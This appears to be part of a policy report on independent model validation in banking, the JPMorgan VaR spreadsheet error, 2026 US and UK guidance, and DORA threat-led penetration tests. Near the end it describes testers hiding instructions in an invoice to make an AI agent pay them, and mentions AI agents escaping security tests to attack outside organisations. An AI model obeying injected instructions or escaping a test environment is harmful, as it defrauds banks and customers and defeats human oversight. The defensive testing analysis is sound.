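Side-effect reporting depends on patients and doctors knowing which drug the patient took, and the packet carries a batch number. An AI-written discharge summary could likewise carry the software's name and version and an address for reporting errors. A regulator could then calculate reporting ratios and notice, for example, that wrong doses made up an unusually large share of the complaints about one version. Such reporting would work poorly for CV screening, because rejected applicants rarely discover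 errors.

Batch release is harder to apply to AI. The Qualified Person can judge a million tablets from laboratory tests on a small sample because the factory made them all the same way. A language model's answers vary with the questions, so good answers to one kind of question are little evidence of how it will answer another. An AI company could still name a person who must approve each version and can refuse it, but that person would have much weaker evidence than a laboratory report.

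## Finance: independent model validation and attack tests on live systems

Large banks already employ people who can reject a new version of a model. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and estimate how much they could lose. US supervisors have long expected staff outside the development team to check these models. EU law adds a test in which hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems.

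### How a bank checks its own models

The best-known account of independent model validation is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Under the guidance, a bank keeps an inventory of its models. Each entry records what the model is for, where its inputs come from, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it and when someone last validated it.

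Validation means checking that a model works as intended, generally by people who neither built nor use it and have no stake in the result. They examine its design and data, change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, try extreme values and compare its results with another model's. If they find serious flaws, the bank should reject the model or restrict its use until someone fixes them.

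The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people with the incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and the influence to get the model changed. A bank can show that influence by listing the models it changed because of validation. If a validation team has approved 200 models without changing any, its reviews are probably a formality.

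Validators and developers still work for the same bank. The bank loses its own money if a model underestimates defaults, so it has more reason to want honest validation than the clients who pay for New York's bias audits. It has less reason to worry about the model rejecting good applicants, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

Once a model is in use, the bank compares its forecasts with what happened, which is called back-testing. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect 200 defaults, though the number would usually fall between about 173 and 227 by chance. If 260 borrowers default, the model probably underestimates the risk of default. The real range is wider because borrowers tend to default together in a recession.

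The bank should also track cases where staff overrule the model, and whether they turn out to be right. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. The bank can eventually judge loans that staff approved against the model's advice by whether the borrowers repay, but it cannot judge refusals this way because there are no repayments to observe.

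The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. Bank examiners can read a bank's model inventory and validation reports, but the bank sets its own acceptance thresholds.

### How JPMorgan's faulty model passed review

Less than ten months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that roughly halved its estimate of the risk from its huge bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had made the bets in London. Other traders nicknamed the man behind them, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale". They lost the bank at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

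JPMorgan limited such bets partly through value at risk (VaR), here the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office's bets pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office sought approval for a new model. When the new model took effect, the office's own VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

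The bank's internal inquiry, published in January 2013, found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next. One formula was supposed to measure how far a rate had moved relative to the average of its old and new values:

(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided by the sum instead:

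(new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave a change of 4.8% instead of the correct 9.5%. The error halved every change, so the market looked half as volatile as it was.

If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, a portfolio's losses will exceed a halved VaR on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Back-testing over 60 trading days can usually detect a difference that large. In that time, losses should exceed VaR about three times with a correct model and about 12 times with the faulty one. Flagging any model with seven or more such losses would catch the faulty one about 97% of the time and wrongly flag a correct one about 3% of the time.

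JPMorgan had a separate model review group, which approved the Chief Investment Office's new value-at-risk model on 30 January 2012. According to the bank's inquiry, the group required only limited back-testing and didn't question the results enough. It also let the office start using the model before replacing the manual spreadsheets. The new model halved the value-at-risk figure, but this did not alarm staff because they thought the old model was too cautious and expected a lower figure. US supervisory guidance from 2011 calls for an investigation when a model's results differ from its benchmark. The reviewers were formally separate from the developers, but the office was over its risk limit and pressed them for a quick answer.

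The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the portfolio's face value had tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. Another risk measure had indicated in February 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

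The subcommittee also found that traders had valued their positions at overly favorable prices to hide losses. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. Back-testing can't work if the recorded outcomes are false, so someone independent has to check the prices as well as the model.

The OCC had examiners working inside JPMorgan. The bank told them about the breached limits and the new model, but left the office's results out of some of its regular reports, and the OCC didn't follow up on the warnings it had. In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. US and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in 2013.

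The spreadsheet error removed one reason to stop trading, but it didn't cause the losses by itself. Managers were ignoring other reasons to stop, and they might have ignored a correct VaR too.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the inventory, effective challenge and comparison with outcomes, but is shorter and looser. Britain's closest equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which took effect in May 2024.

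| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks allowed to calculate their capital with internal models |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model warrants | More often for riskier models |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | No set structure, but challengers need "sufficient independence" | Independent of the model's developers |
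| Software that produces text | Outside the definition of a model | Generative AI excluded | Can count as a model |

The US agencies also said that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of models. The same month, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the examiners' handbook on the subject and the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

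The case for loosening the rules is reasonable. A full yearly review of a stable, unimportant model wastes time that validators could spend on a dangerous one, and the OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate models annually. JPMorgan's failure also happened under the stricter rules. But the promise not to criticise banks is harder to defend. Validators have to slow down colleagues who want to start using a model, and the prospect of an examiner's criticism gave them some of the influence they need for effective challenge.

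The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory, but the new text omits the 2011 warning that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk".

SS1/23 requires each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for managing its model risk, so supervisors know whom to question after a failure like JPMorgan's.

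### Generative AI and the examiners

The 2026 guidance covers ordinary machine learning, such as a model that predicts defaults, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that bankers have to settle many of the concerns about agents on their own.

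The exclusion changed less than it might seem, because the 2011 definition covered only models with quantitative output. It would have included a language model that scored borrowers, but probably not one that wrote letters to them. The 2011 text still called for "a rigorous control process" for methods outside the definition, whereas the 2026 text leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. SS1/23 avoids much of the problem because its definition includes models with qualitative output, but it predates most banks' use of generative AI and gives little detail on how to validate such systems.

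US officials soon began to address the gap. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had called for a review of whether guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The agencies planned a public request for information on banks' use of AI, and the law firm Orrick (2026) expected it could shape what supervisors later ask of banks. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

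On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework covers 16 subjects, including human control, testing, suppliers and recovery from failures. It bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

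This avoids the main weakness of the draft EU rules for medicine factories, which apply based on a model's type. But the framework describes what banks "may" do and, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations. An examiner can ask whether a bank has tested its payment agent, but the framework doesn't specify what result the agent should achieve.

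Supervisors had been asking questions well before then. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that routine bank examinations now covered AI. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). That month, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners could use their existing tools.

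Bowman's emphasis varied with the subject. In July she wanted a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. In September, speaking about cyberattacks, she called for "proactive risk management" by banks' boards and managers, though she still wanted supervision to depend on a bank's size and complexity, according to Campbell. The two positions are compatible, but a small bank that buys the same AI agent as a large one may face the same attack.

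Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators in October to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. The senator warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

### Models the bank cannot see inside

Banks bought models long before they bought AI, so the 2011 guidance covers suppliers in some detail. The supplier should provide evidence of how it developed and tested the product, explain its limits and keep monitoring its performance. The bank should learn enough about the development data to judge whether the data represent its own customers. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the bank should rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the outputs with another model's. The bank should also measure the model's results on its own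 cases and have a plan in case it loses the supplier.

The 2026 guidance keeps the principle that banks should validate models they buy, but in much less detail, and it doesn't apply to generative AI. Under SS1/23, banks should satisfy themselves that a supplier's model has been validated as strictly as their own. Many would probably struggle, since most firms in the Bank of England's survey relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, asked for clarity about what regulators expect when a bank buys AI.

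The review of a model's design is the traditional check that is hardest to apply to large language models. A bank that buys access to one can't examine the training data, and even the developer can't explain most individual answers. But the bank can test how well the model does the bank's own work, using private records that the supplier is unlikely to have trained on.

Suppose a bank uses an outside model to sort customer complaints and flag those that suggest fraud. Staff select 1,000 old complaints, agree on the right answers and keep the set away from the supplier as far as they can. The current version gets 950 right. Then the supplier releases an update, which gets 930 right:

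| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 910 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 30 |

Because both versions saw the same complaints, the bank can look only at the 60 that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen less than 2% of the time. If the bank had instead tested them on two different sets of complaints, a fall from 95% to 93% could easily be chance. The bank should also read the 40 new mistakes, since a few missed frauds could matter more than all 20 improvements. The old guidance recommended this kind of parallel test whenever someone adjusted a model.

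The method works only if the bank knows when the model changes and can keep the old version until it finishes testing. The bank could require both in its contract with the supplier. If the supplier refuses, the bank can run the test set every day and watch for changes in the results, but by then customers are already using the new version. That is a good reason to choose another supplier for a payment agent, though it may not matter for a tool that drafts internal emails. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets banks adapt validation to models that suppliers update continuously, but doesn't specify how.

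Testing by each bank also misses the risk that comes from many banks relying on the same model. If an update made the model overlook a type of fraud, all of them could miss that fraud at once. Each bank's validators might see a small fall in performance, but only a supervisor could see that it was happening at all of the banks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, partly addresses this. It lets European supervisors directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to finance. The supervisors can demand information, inspect premises and fine a company daily if it doesn't co-operate. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can reach their models through the cloud companies on the list. Supervisors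 can recommend changes but can't order a designated company to make them, so their strongest option is to make banks stop using the service.

### Attacking a bank on purpose

DORA also requires banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies to test their systems. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers may be employees, but they must be independent of the systems they test. Methods range from searching for known flaws to reviewing source code and trying to break in. More detailed rules require automated scans of these systems at least weekly.

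Authorities select some firms, mainly large or highly connected ones, to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In this much harder exercise, skilled attackers imitate criminals or states known to target the firm. The EU adopted detailed rules for these tests in 2025, based on a scheme the European Central Bank had run since 2018.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preparation | A small control team inside the firm chooses the critical functions to attack and hires the testers, and the authority approves the scope |
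| Threat intelligence | An outside provider studies who might attack the firm and how, and the control team picks at least three scenarios |
| Attack | The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks without the defenders' knowledge |
| Closure | The testers report what they did, then replay the attack with the defenders |
| Follow-up | The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses |

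Only the control team and a few others know about the test, because the bank's security staff would watch more closely than usual if they knew. When the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example by giving them a working password. The testers can then find out what an attacker could do after getting past the outer defences, instead of spending 12 weeks trying to get in.

The law requires testing on live systems because a copy rarely includes everything an attacker could exploit, such as a forgotten account or a tired employee at the help desk. The test could disrupt real payments, so the control team can suspend it, and outside testers must carry insurance.

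A firm may use its own staff as the attackers if the authority approves, but it must hire outside testers for every third test. On a three-year cycle, outsiders might therefore test the firm only once in nine years. The biggest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. The threat intelligence for every test must also come from outside the firm, so that employees can't choose only the attacks they expect to stop.

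At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, which lets authorities in other EU countries accept the result instead of requiring their own test. Customers can't tell from the attestation whether the firm's defences worked, because a bank whose payment system was breached in the first week gets the same document as one that withstood all 12 weeks of attacks. The test is valuable for the repairs that follow, and DORA sets no threshold for passing. This is sensible, because a bank that risked failing would have a reason to choose easy targets.

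If a bank uses AI in a critical function, the test can include it. For example, the testers could hide instructions in an invoice and see whether an AI agent pays money into their account. Under DORA, contracts for critical functions must require technology suppliers to co-operate with these tests. If attacking one bank's service could harm the supplier's other customers, several banks can share one test of that supplier. Both kinds of test show what an attacker could make the model do. This matters more for security than the training data, which banks don't get from either test.

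### Whether every three years is enough

When tests are three years apart, the latest result is on average about 18 months old. The length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow about 200-fold between tests at the doubling time Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026. That trend may not last three years, but even much slower growth would make the threat intelligence from an old test a poor description of current attackers.

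Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models and the banks' ability to control autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they were concerned that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had feared. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but the emphasis on recovery suggests that supervisors expect some attacks to succeed regardless of test results.

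Holding the full test every year would be difficult. A single test can take most of a year, including preparation and closure, and skilled testers are scarce. Each attack also puts live payments at some risk. Much of what the test measures, such as whether staff notice an intruder and whether managers react sensibly, changes more slowly than software. The yearly tests and weekly scans also continue between full tests.

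Those lighter tests still leave a gap. A scan finds only known flaws, while AI can now find new ones, and a yearly test can miss many updates. Banks could fill much of the gap by using AI as the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins to AISI's hardest simulated network cost so little that a bank could afford to run similar attacks on a copy of its systems after every major update. Using a copy matters because AI agents have already escaped from security tests and attacked outside organisations.

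The full live test could then stay on roughly its present schedule, but happen earlier after a major change, such as giving an AI agent permission to move money. DORA already lets an authority ask a firm to test more often when the firm's risks justify it, so supervisors could do this without a new law.
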